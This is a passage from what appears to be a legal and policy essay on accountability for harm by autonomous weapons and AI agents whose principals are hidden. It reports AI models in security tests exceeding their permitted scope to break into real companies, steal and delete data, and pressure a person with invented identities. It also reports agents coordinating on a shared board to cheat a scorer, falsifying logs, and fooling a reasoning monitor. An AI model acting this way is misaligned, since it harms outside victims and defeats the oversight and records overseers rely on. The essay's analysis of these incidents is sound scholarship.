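Human Rights Watch could accept all of this and still maintain that there is a gap, because removing a captain from command is not a criminal conviction. Filler describes what a professional force can demand of its own officers. That would be valuable and doesn't require a court to find a guilty mind, but it depends on the force wanting to know who was responsible. A government that works through a deniable liaison has also made an institutional choice, which is to keep anyone from finding out.

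He comes closest to this problem when he discusses cyber operations, where he says the difficulty is attribution rather than ethics. That describes the hospital case well if the client ordered the shutdown. Everyone would agree that the client should answer for it, and the only obstacle would be finding the client.

### Sending the bill to the State

Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) accepts that autonomous weapons can break the law of war without anyone being guilty of a crime. But she thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed and might do harm, and opposes extending criminal law to carelessness instead. Fatal accidents are so common in war that if carelessness were a war crime and commanders answered for it, every commander would be a criminal. Prosecutors would bring such cases for political reasons or not at all.

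This is a serious objection to punishing every foreseeable mistake. It has less force against punishing recklessness, which some tribunals have already treated as enough.

Crootof would instead copy national law, which has torts as well as crimes. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a State must pay, whether or not any individual is guilty. The State decides how its weapons are designed and used, and it can afford to compensate people. It already owes reparation for violations by its own forces, so she regards this first version as mainly clarifying existing law. Victims would have to prove a violation, but not what any soldier or programmer was thinking.

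She also thinks States may be more willing to pay if doing so does not label them criminals. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with a partly automated combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives who sued in the United States lost because of the rule protecting combat activities, which also protected the weapon's manufacturer. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, where the Americans disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States settled for $61.8 million in compensation for the families, without admitting fault.

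The United States had also offered to compensate the families soon after the disaster, years before the settlement, which supports Crootof's view that States object less to paying than to being blamed. But everyone knew whose ship had fired, and the US Navy never publicly punished anyone. Human Rights Watch would say that this is compensation without accountability. Crootof answers that criminal law exists to condemn moral wrongs, and that an accident without a guilty person calls for repair instead. They disagree partly about what punishment is for. If it is mainly meant to deter, there is little point in punishing someone for an error nobody could have foreseen, and making the State pay might do more to change how it uses its weapons. But if victims are entitled to see someone condemned, payment alone will not be enough.

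Crootof's later work covers more than machines. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) points out that a lawful attack can still kill civilians, in which case nobody owes them anything. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) proposes a system for all civilian harm in armed conflict. This partly answers Heller, because a family whose house was hit by ordinary artillery would also have a claim. The system would not treat machines as worse than soldiers or accept soldiers' mistakes as a reason to leave victims with nothing.

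Civilians would be the claimants. They rarely have a right to compensation under international law, and States tend to set up separate bodies for particular crises. Crootof's example is the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, which would help Ukrainians but not the victims of other wars. She says a general system would require States to settle how serious the harm must be, what standard of liability and causation applies, which defences are available, and what remedies victims can get. The standard of liability is especially important. Under strict liability, a family would not have to prove carelessness, but a negligence standard would bring back many of the old problems of proof.

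The remaining obstacle is finding somewhere to bring the claim. States are generally immune in other countries' courts for what their armed forces do. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. A State can waive its immunity or accept the jurisdiction of an international claims body, but the States that use autonomous weapons most will have the most to lose by agreeing. Some States already make voluntary payments to civilians whom their forces have harmed, which suggests that they object mainly to being obliged to pay.

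### What States have agreed

Both a ban and a permanent claims system would need the consent of States. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few States can block an agreement.

In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles. One, which the Lieber Institute quotes, says that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another says that States must ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

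As Jenks observes, nobody can seriously dispute that machines are not accountable, but this does not mean that a human will be responsible for every accident. The principle rules out blaming the drone but does not establish whom to blame instead. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* criticizes the lack of progress since 2019 and proposes "imputed accountability" for cases where no individual can be held to account and technical evidence is unreliable.

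The convention's members later asked an expert group to draw up elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, but left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The draft the group discussed in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances in which a weapon is used. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so courts must still rely on the general rules of criminal law and State responsibility.

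Even a binding rule about chains of command might not help when a State is hiding its role. In the market case, a government could have an orderly chain of command leading to the liaison, record every decision, and keep all of it secret. The rule would help outsiders only if it also required the government to disclose its records or let somebody inspect them.

### When the State is hidden too

Suppose witnesses in the market case know only that the liaison was a foreigner, and nobody can say which State sent him.

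A ban might have prevented the attack. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups once armies have them, and a treaty could make it harder for the militia to get the drones. It would do much less for the families afterwards, because a government that can hide its part in an attack can also hide its breach of a treaty. Human Rights Watch hopes that a ban would shame even States that refuse to join, but nobody can shame a State without knowing which one it is. Human Rights Watch also concedes that the State using the weapon would be easy to hold responsible, which does not apply here either.

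Heller would probably point out that the liaison would have been just as hard to find if the militia had used mortars, so his protection comes mainly from secrecy, not from the drones' autonomy. Heller does admit one gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when a human is responsible for a war crime, nobody can identify him, and his group is outside any chain of command.

The liaison presumably has superiors, so strictly he falls outside this exception. But investigators who do not know which State he works for cannot find those superiors, so the result is the same. Heller also expects a weapon's system to keep some trace of an order to commit a crime. The drones might well have recorded the coordinates the officer entered, but that record would not show who gave him those coordinates.

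The drones' autonomy does make one difference that Heller's argument misses. A mortar shell lands more or less where someone aimed it, so the crater is evidence of the coordinates. If the drones choose their own targets, the liaison, if found, can say that he sent the position of the barracks and that the software chose what to hit. Without a reliable record of what he sent, that would be hard to disprove.

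Bo's approach would have investigators examine how the coordinates, the software and the officer's decision combined. They might find that the officer ignored a known fault, and the reforms she expects would make it easier to convict him. But those reforms would not help anyone reach the liaison, so the officer could bear the blame for both.

Crootof would spare the families from having to prove anyone guilty, but they would still have to name a State. Her reasoning is easiest to apply when a national army uses its own weapons. Here a militia launched the drones, so the families would also have to show that the attack legally counted as that State's act.

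One way round this would be for every State with autonomous weapons to contribute to a fund. The fund could pay the families while the responsible State remained unknown, much as vaccine injury schemes pay people without proof of fault. But the State that sent the liaison would pay no more than if it had never been involved.

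## How much a remote director can control and foresee

Heller and his critics disagree partly about facts, namely how far people can control a machine they have set to work and how well they can foresee its mistakes. These facts matter differently to each theory, because command responsibility depends on the ability to step in, indirect perpetration on intent, negligence on foreseeability, and respondeat superior on whether the harmful act was part of the assigned work.

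Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody was hiding in these cases, so they are useful for studying control and foresight separately from the problem of finding the director.

### Four exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, it had given a version of its model Claude a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. But a configuration error had left the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards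 against hacking that Anthropic's released products have.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data in the fictional company it was meant to attack. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It made this mistake about the same company in four separate runs.

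Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated.

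During an exercise, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched the surrounding network, mistook a real company's systems for part of the exercise and broke into them. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and issued a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

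The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no person intervened in any of them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular knew about the internet access until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to check its records. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. The check covered 141,006 runs but missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January and came to light only in August.

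Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while noting that many factors had contributed. That commits the company to making repairs but does not admit legal liability. In July it also thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind, saying that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Whoever runs a test may be responsible for a faulty set-up, but if the model was reckless, whoever trained it may be responsible too. Anthropic trained the models and ran the tests, whereas the contractor in the hospital case only rents his model.

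### Meta, Google, a government institute and a fitness class

According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's security and reportedly made changes to that company's internal system. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that it had not involved a sophisticated attack.

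Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that Meta promised to publish its findings. In its statement, Meta explained how the model got out but did not say who should answer for the damage. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that August to question its containment, its ability to detect unusual behaviour as it happened, and how it decided to reduce safeguards during tests.

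Google's models entered three companies' servers in May, but the public did not learn of it until September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular was again running the test and that the models apparently took no information. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the incident to an error in the testing partner's set-up. Three developers had thus relied on the same contractor, and the problem had gone unnoticed for months.

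The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, acknowledged that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, Ortutay reports, an agent invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard.

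The Australian case is the only one of these that arose outside a test, and the evidence for it is thin. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Axios doesn't mention anyone accepting responsibility, and nothing suggests the man asked the agent to hack anything. Although the stakes were small, the case resembles the hospital shutdown because the agent allegedly caused harm through the means it chose to reach an ordinary goal.

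### The ability to stop an agent

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access, and the UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Both had plenty of control by the tribunals' standard, which is the material ability to prevent harm. They did not use it earlier because they did not know anything was wrong.

Physical distance does little to hinder an operator, who can read an agent's log from anywhere. Bemba's investigators, by contrast, depended on local authorities to reach witnesses abroad. The operator's difficulty is how much there is to read and when the warning signs appear in the log.

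In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions against its proper target before it turned to the real company. A supervisor could have checked the first seven-eighths of the log without finding the attack. Mythos 5, by contrast, reached the internet at about its thirtieth action and settled on its plan by about its seventieth. It did not publish the package until more than 1,300 actions later, so anyone following the run would have had ample time to intervene.

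Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with changes to test what an intervention would have achieved. In the Mythos 5 run, it added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Steps the model took after the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Opus 4.7 was less likely to interact with the real company's site when told that it lacked permission. It went on to interact with the site in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, but in only 23 percent when a notice from the site said that access was not permitted, and in most of those it only read information. It never did so after a firm message from the operator. When the research model was told that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of losing its target.

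These results come from only a handful of runs, but they suggest that an operator can have considerable control through precautions that take little effort, such as a clear list of permitted systems and a working stop command. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope at the start would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The replays cast some doubt on this, because the reminder lost more than half its effect within three steps and these jobs ran for well over a thousand steps. An operator would be safer restricting what the agent can reach, or repeating the limits as it works.

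Monitoring software helps, though not always. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours. But another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written arguments led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

### How well people supervise machines

Human supervisors also tend to rely too much on automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments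 contradicted it.

Expertise reduces this tendency but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

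Both experiments involved short, separate judgements by people who were paying attention. Following an agent through a thousand steps is a different and probably harder task, so a person who approves each action may have effective control over the agent and still catch few of its errors. That weakens the case for blaming the approver and gives more reason to ask whether whoever designed the arrangement should have expected more of the approver than people can do.

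Observers may be less forgiving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more. If both had, they blamed the machine less than they blamed a human in the same role. Jurors who reacted this way would tend to blame the nearest human too much, as Elish feared. In the experiment, though, the human's error was clear, while a real court would first have to decide whether missing one line in a long log was an error.

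A director who gives an agent only a goal may still have a fair idea of how it will reach that goal, and may prefer not to spell it out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could leave the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent chose full honesty. The rest could seek more profit without ever telling the machine to lie.

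### Whether the next operator has reason to know

When Google's models entered the three companies' servers in May, no developer had yet disclosed an incident of this kind. Anthropic has a slightly weaker case for saying it could not have foreseen such behaviour. It says it saw no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release, but it had already published reports describing milder forms of the same behaviour in its models. Since July, anyone who runs an agent has been able to read about these break-ins in the news, but it is an open question whether that gives the next operator reason to know that their own agent might do something similar.

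The Yugoslavia tribunal's rule offers some support for treating a report about one copy of a model as notice about the next. Under that rule, even hearing that some of his soldiers have been drinking can put a commander on notice. If a machine can be a subordinate at all, a report about one copy is in some ways better evidence than a report of drinking, because the next copy has had exactly the same training.

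But the soldiers in that example are the commander's own. Reports that another army's troops have looted a town do not give him reason to suspect his. Models differ too. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on.

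How often agents cause harm is hard to judge from the published figures. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, whereas the UK institute's figure was roughly one in five. The figures aren't comparable because the institute had given its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have been able to get out. To judge his own risk, an operator has to look at what his agent can reach and what he has asked it to do.

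On that approach, the answer differs by operator. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class probably had no reason to expect a break-in, but the company that supplied his agent might have had one. The contractor in the hospital case has a much weaker claim that he was surprised. He sent an agent into another company's network to take data, with an open-ended goal and apparently no list of systems to leave alone. These are close to the conditions in which the tests went wrong. None of these reports help the officer in the market case, because they concern language models in computer networks. He would need information about his drones, such as an earlier strike on the wrong kind of building.

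### Foreseeing the kind of harm and foreseeing the act

Even the contractor could not have predicted that a particular sub-agent would switch off a particular scheduling system. Matthias thought this sort of ignorance rules out responsibility, but the law usually does not require such specific foresight.

A defendant is liable in negligence only if the kind of harm was foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody would have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the workmen's employer was liable.

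The patients would make the same argument, but they would also have to prove that physical injury was foreseeable. The published incidents involved stolen and deleted data, not physical injury, so they gave an operator more reason to expect intrusions than harm to patients. But the contractor also knew that his target supplied hospitals. A careful person who knew both facts would have foreseen that disrupting a system might hurt someone.

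It is unclear whether a court would agree. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* notes that judges have yet to settle whether an autonomous agent is a foreseeable risk. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that victims will probably have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its AI, while standards of reasonable practice are still forming. The incident reports should help to shape those standards. Once several developers have explained that they failed to check internet access or to say which systems were in scope, an operator who later makes the same mistakes will find it harder to call that conduct reasonable.

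Command responsibility also depends on the kind of crime, but defines it more narrowly. In the 2003 appeal of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a Bosnian Serb prison, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that knowing about beatings does not necessarily give a superior reason to know about torture. Reports of data theft alone would therefore not put a commander on notice that his agents might attack a hospital. If the contractor counts as a civilian superior under the Rome Statute, he would be even harder to hold responsible, because the test of knowledge is stricter and news about other people's agents falls well short of it.

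Prosecuting the contractor as the perpetrator of a crime under the Rome Statute would require the strongest proof that he foresaw the shutdown itself. Prosecutors would have to show that he intended it or was virtually certain it would happen, and even the 80 percent rate for Mythos 5 in the simulation is not virtual certainty. Published incidents are more relevant to national offences that require only recklessness, provided prosecutors can show that the contractor knew about them.

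Respondeat superior does not require the employer to have foreseen anything. If the law treated agents as employees, the main issue would be whether the break-ins fell within the scope of their work, and the evidence suggests they did. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond the exercises it had set them, and some of them tried to stop. They overreached in the course of the job, and every published case makes it easier to argue that overreaching is a characteristic risk of using such agents.

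Rules that base liability on what someone knew can discourage people from finding out. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, and lawyers can now quote its reports against it if something similar happens again. An operator who never opens his agent's log leaves less evidence of what he knew. The rules on negligent supervision and deliberate ignorance partly address this problem, but they work best against someone who had access to the log.

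The client in the hospital case could not stop the agent, read its plans or limit what it could reach, and he may not have known that the contractor was using one. If he didn't know, he would have had no warning from the incident reports, and the patients would have to show that he expected some kind of break-in, whoever or whatever carried it out.

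## Whether the hidden principal can be found

Before the patients can prove what the client expected, someone has to identify the client. Their chances of doing so depend on who holds the evidence and whether those holders have a reason to share it.

### Two investigations of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software weaknesses. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI later let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had set up a message board in a software store they shared. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake,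 and they used the board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the agents' escape to 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours.

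Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring software flagged, and it used AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents. But the company did not know which model powered the agents or whether a vendor hosted it, let alone who had set them to work. An investigator who traced the attack only to the nearest computers would have blamed another victim, because the agents had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and attacked from there. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face later had to clarify that Modal itself had not been hacked.

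OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but did not recognise it. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents that were misusing the software store, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

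The link to OpenAI emerged three days later. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI examined an account on an outside storage service where its agents had been keeping files. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day.

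OpenAI was the developer, vendor, operator and principal, and it was not trying to hide. If the contractor in the hospital case had been in OpenAI's place, he would have had no reason to contact Hugging Face, which would have been left with a server name and a storage account. Those are useful clues, but following them up can require several companies to cooperate, and perhaps a court order for each.

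Once officials knew who the principal was, they could act. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), 15 states demanded answers on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI came forward. California sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single it out.

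Finding the principal also revealed evidence from its files, including the June and early July alerts, which no outsider could have learned of while the attacker was still unknown. Those alerts concerned OpenAI's own agents, so they are much closer to the warnings that tribunals look for than news about somebody else's agents would be.

### A campaign that the vendor noticed first

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, it closed the group's accounts and notified affected organisations.

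The operators divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or deciding what to steal. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

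Those few minutes are important evidence of guilt. Nobody approved the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the people using these accounts plainly meant to break in. Anthropic's records could show what they typed and when, but not who they were. They had also lied to Claude about themselves.

Anthropic nevertheless identified the group as Chinese and State-sponsored. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), the company made this assessment with high confidence. The public report describes a well-resourced and professionally coordinated operation, which seems to have passed its access to other teams for further work. A State's hackers might behave like this, but so might a skilled private group that sells secrets. The report contains no evidence linking the group to China, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that the company can see only how people use Claude. Anthropic may have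 withheld good evidence to protect its methods, but outsiders cannot check it.

"State-sponsored" is also looser than the legal tests for attribution, and Anthropic could close an account without meeting any of them.

### Marking what the agent reads

Investigators should not have to depend on two companies happening to share information. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the victim's evidence to the vendor's with "canaries", marks that an investigator plants in material the agent will read.

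Suppose an AI agent is sending people fraudulent messages. A police force or a platform's abuse team replies to one with a made-up reference code. The investigators note when the agent read the reply and ask model vendors to search their logs for the code around that time. If the agent passed the reply to a hosted model, the code will be in that vendor's log, linked to an account.

In the tests, such searches found every code that reached the model. But agents often summarise or transcribe what they read, which can destroy an exact code even if nobody is trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues therefore also used marks that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A single mark of this kind isn't enough to identify anyone, since many callers are angry, for example. The investigator therefore plants a random combination of marks, and the vendor looks for sessions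 (continuous runs of an agent) that contain most of them.

They tested these combinations on artificial conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The last column below shows how many false matches each rate would produce in 10,000 unmarked sessions.

| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False candidates per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
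| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

An idealised example shows why the number of matches matters so much. Suppose there are five marks, and each appears by chance in 10 percent of sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unmarked session contains at least four of them is

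5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

Among 10,000 sessions, that gives about 4.6 false candidates. If the vendor requires all five marks, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the expected number of false candidates falls to 0.1.

The real results were much worse than this, partly because the marks were more common. In the hacking exercises, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, more than a fifth. Real marks may also tend to occur together. The hacking figure is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

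A vendor's search therefore produces a list of accounts to investigate, not proof against any of them. The marks are also less reliable when an operator knows about the scheme and tries to defeat it. With five marks and the same thresholds, the search then still found 94 percent of marked web pages, but only 19 percent of marked conversations.

### Where the vendor's log runs out

The method works only if vendors keep logs and search them honestly before deleting them. It doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. Chocron and colleagues accept this limit because the most capable models are usually hosted, and they note that even the group behind the Claude Code campaign used a hosted model. But when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems, hosted models refused to process the attack data, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model,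 on its own machines. If that model could help reconstruct a complicated attack, an intruder could presumably do serious work with a similar one.

Even a complete log can contain false entries. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to make a record show one command while they ran another, to try to fool the scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. A log like this could still show whose agent caused a harm, but it would be a less reliable guide to how the harm happened. That matters most for theories that depend on what the operator could have seen.

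In the hospital case, the agent has finished its work, so it is too late to plant a mark. But Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long text can serve as one if it is unique among the sessions the vendor searches. A sentence from a stolen record might be enough, provided the agent sent it to the model and the vendor still has the log. Even then, the search would lead only to the contractor.

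### Recording the owner in advance

Other proposals would record who is responsible for an agent before it does any harm. The simplest is an agent ID, a digital label that the agent shows to the websites and services it uses. IDs are more useful with a registry where people can look them up. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) compares it to the internet's domain name system, which, together with security certificates, helps people verify who is behind a website.

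A second approach copies the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Vendors would have to do the same before running a customer's agents. Arbel and colleagues draw the same comparison when they argue that the law must be able to connect an AI's actions to a human.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and people own. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, and the AI system managing the company could give other agents limited permission to act for it. The law would require identifiable human owners and could hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems running such a company to avoid harming people, because damages would use up money the systems need for their own goals.

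None of these schemes would reveal the client in the hospital case. The ID would lead to whoever registered the agent, the vendor's checks to whoever opened the account, and the A-corp to its owner. The contractor could be all three, and he could give his real name and follow every rule while keeping his client secret.

Banks have a similar problem with companies whose listed owner is acting for someone else. The United States passed a law requiring many companies to report the people who ultimately own or control them, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a strict version of that rule would miss the client, who buys a service from the contractor's business but doesn't own it. To find him, the law would have to make operators record whom each job is for, and a dishonest contractor could enter a false name.

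Identifying the contractor is still valuable because he is a witness. Police can question him, read his messages and trace the payment he received, and he may name the client in return for a lighter sentence. Customer checks are probably the most useful of these measures for finding him, since they verify a person's identity whether or not the agent identifies itself. An agent ID is more useful for preventing harm, since the supplier's scheduling system could have turned away any agent without one.

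The A-corp holds money that a court can seize even if its owner has disappeared, but a client could set one up with very little money and name someone else as its owner. A business would insist on seeing an A-corp's certificate before signing a contract, because the contract would not bind the A-corp without it. But an agent that breaks into a network doesn't need a contract, so it can act without showing a certificate.

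Lopez describes a hypothetical agent with no owner, called Lucy, which moves money into a digital wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running on its own. Lopez says nobody has documented such an agent, but thinks current technology would allow one. A registry could not name an owner for it. Somebody must have launched it, though, so this is largely an extreme case of a hidden operator. A person who gives an agent money and the ability to copy itself may well have been careless. The company renting out the server would probably be easier to find and could at least switch the agent off.

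### What tracing does to everyone else's privacy

An ID that an agent shows everywhere would let companies and governments link everything its user reads, buys and asks about. A journalist investigating a criminal gang or someone planning to leave a violent partner has good reason to keep an agent anonymous. Identity checks by the vendor reveal less to the websites an agent visits, but they put a verified name next to every request in the vendor's files, where a thief or an intrusive government might find it.

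Chocron and colleagues designed their method to avoid some of this. Ordinary users would not have to register or identify themselves. Vendors would search their own logs, accept requests only from authorised bodies and keep records of those requests for auditors. The investigator would not see the contents of unrelated sessions.

This seems a better trade-off than giving every agent a permanent ID, but a repressive government could plant the marks on a dissident website to learn which accounts belong to people whose agents read the site. The requirement of a legitimate reason offers little protection where the government decides what is legitimate. False matches are a privacy problem too, since someone at the vendor may have to look through hundreds of innocent people's sessions to find the right one.

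### When hiding is cheaper than taking care

The chance of being found affects how careful a principal is. Suppose precautions costing $100,000 would cut the chance of a $2 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. They would reduce the expected harm by $160,000 (8 percent of $2 million), so they are worth taking.

A principal who expects to be found every time has good reason to spend $100,000 on precautions that would save him $160,000 in expected liability. If he expects to be found only half the time, the same precautions would save him just $80,000, which is less than they cost. With these figures, the precautions pay for themselves only if the chance of being found is above 62.5 percent.

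A court could correct for the principals it never finds by doubling the damages against those it does find, but it cannot collect money that a principal doesn't have.

| Principal's situation | Most he can pay | Saving from precautions | Worth $100,000 to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always found | $2 million | $160,000 | Yes |
| Found half the time | $2 million | $80,000 | No |
| Found half the time, damages doubled | $4 million | $160,000 | Yes |
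| The same, but he has only $1 million | $1 million | $40,000 | No |

Better tracing alone would not make the last principal careful. Even if investigators always found him, taking care would save him only $80,000, because he can never lose more than $1 million.

A principal can also pay to become harder to find. A principal who takes the precautions and is always found expects to pay $140,000, with $100,000 going to precautions and $40,000 to liability. A careless principal who is found half the time expects to pay $100,000 in liability. Hiding is therefore cheaper than being careful if halving the chance of being found costs less than $40,000, and a front operator might well charge less than that.

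Doubled damages would also be unfair to careless people who make no attempt to hide. They are nearly always found, and they would pay extra because others are not. Courts could avoid this by increasing damages only for principals who took steps to conceal themselves.

### Insurance and vendor liability

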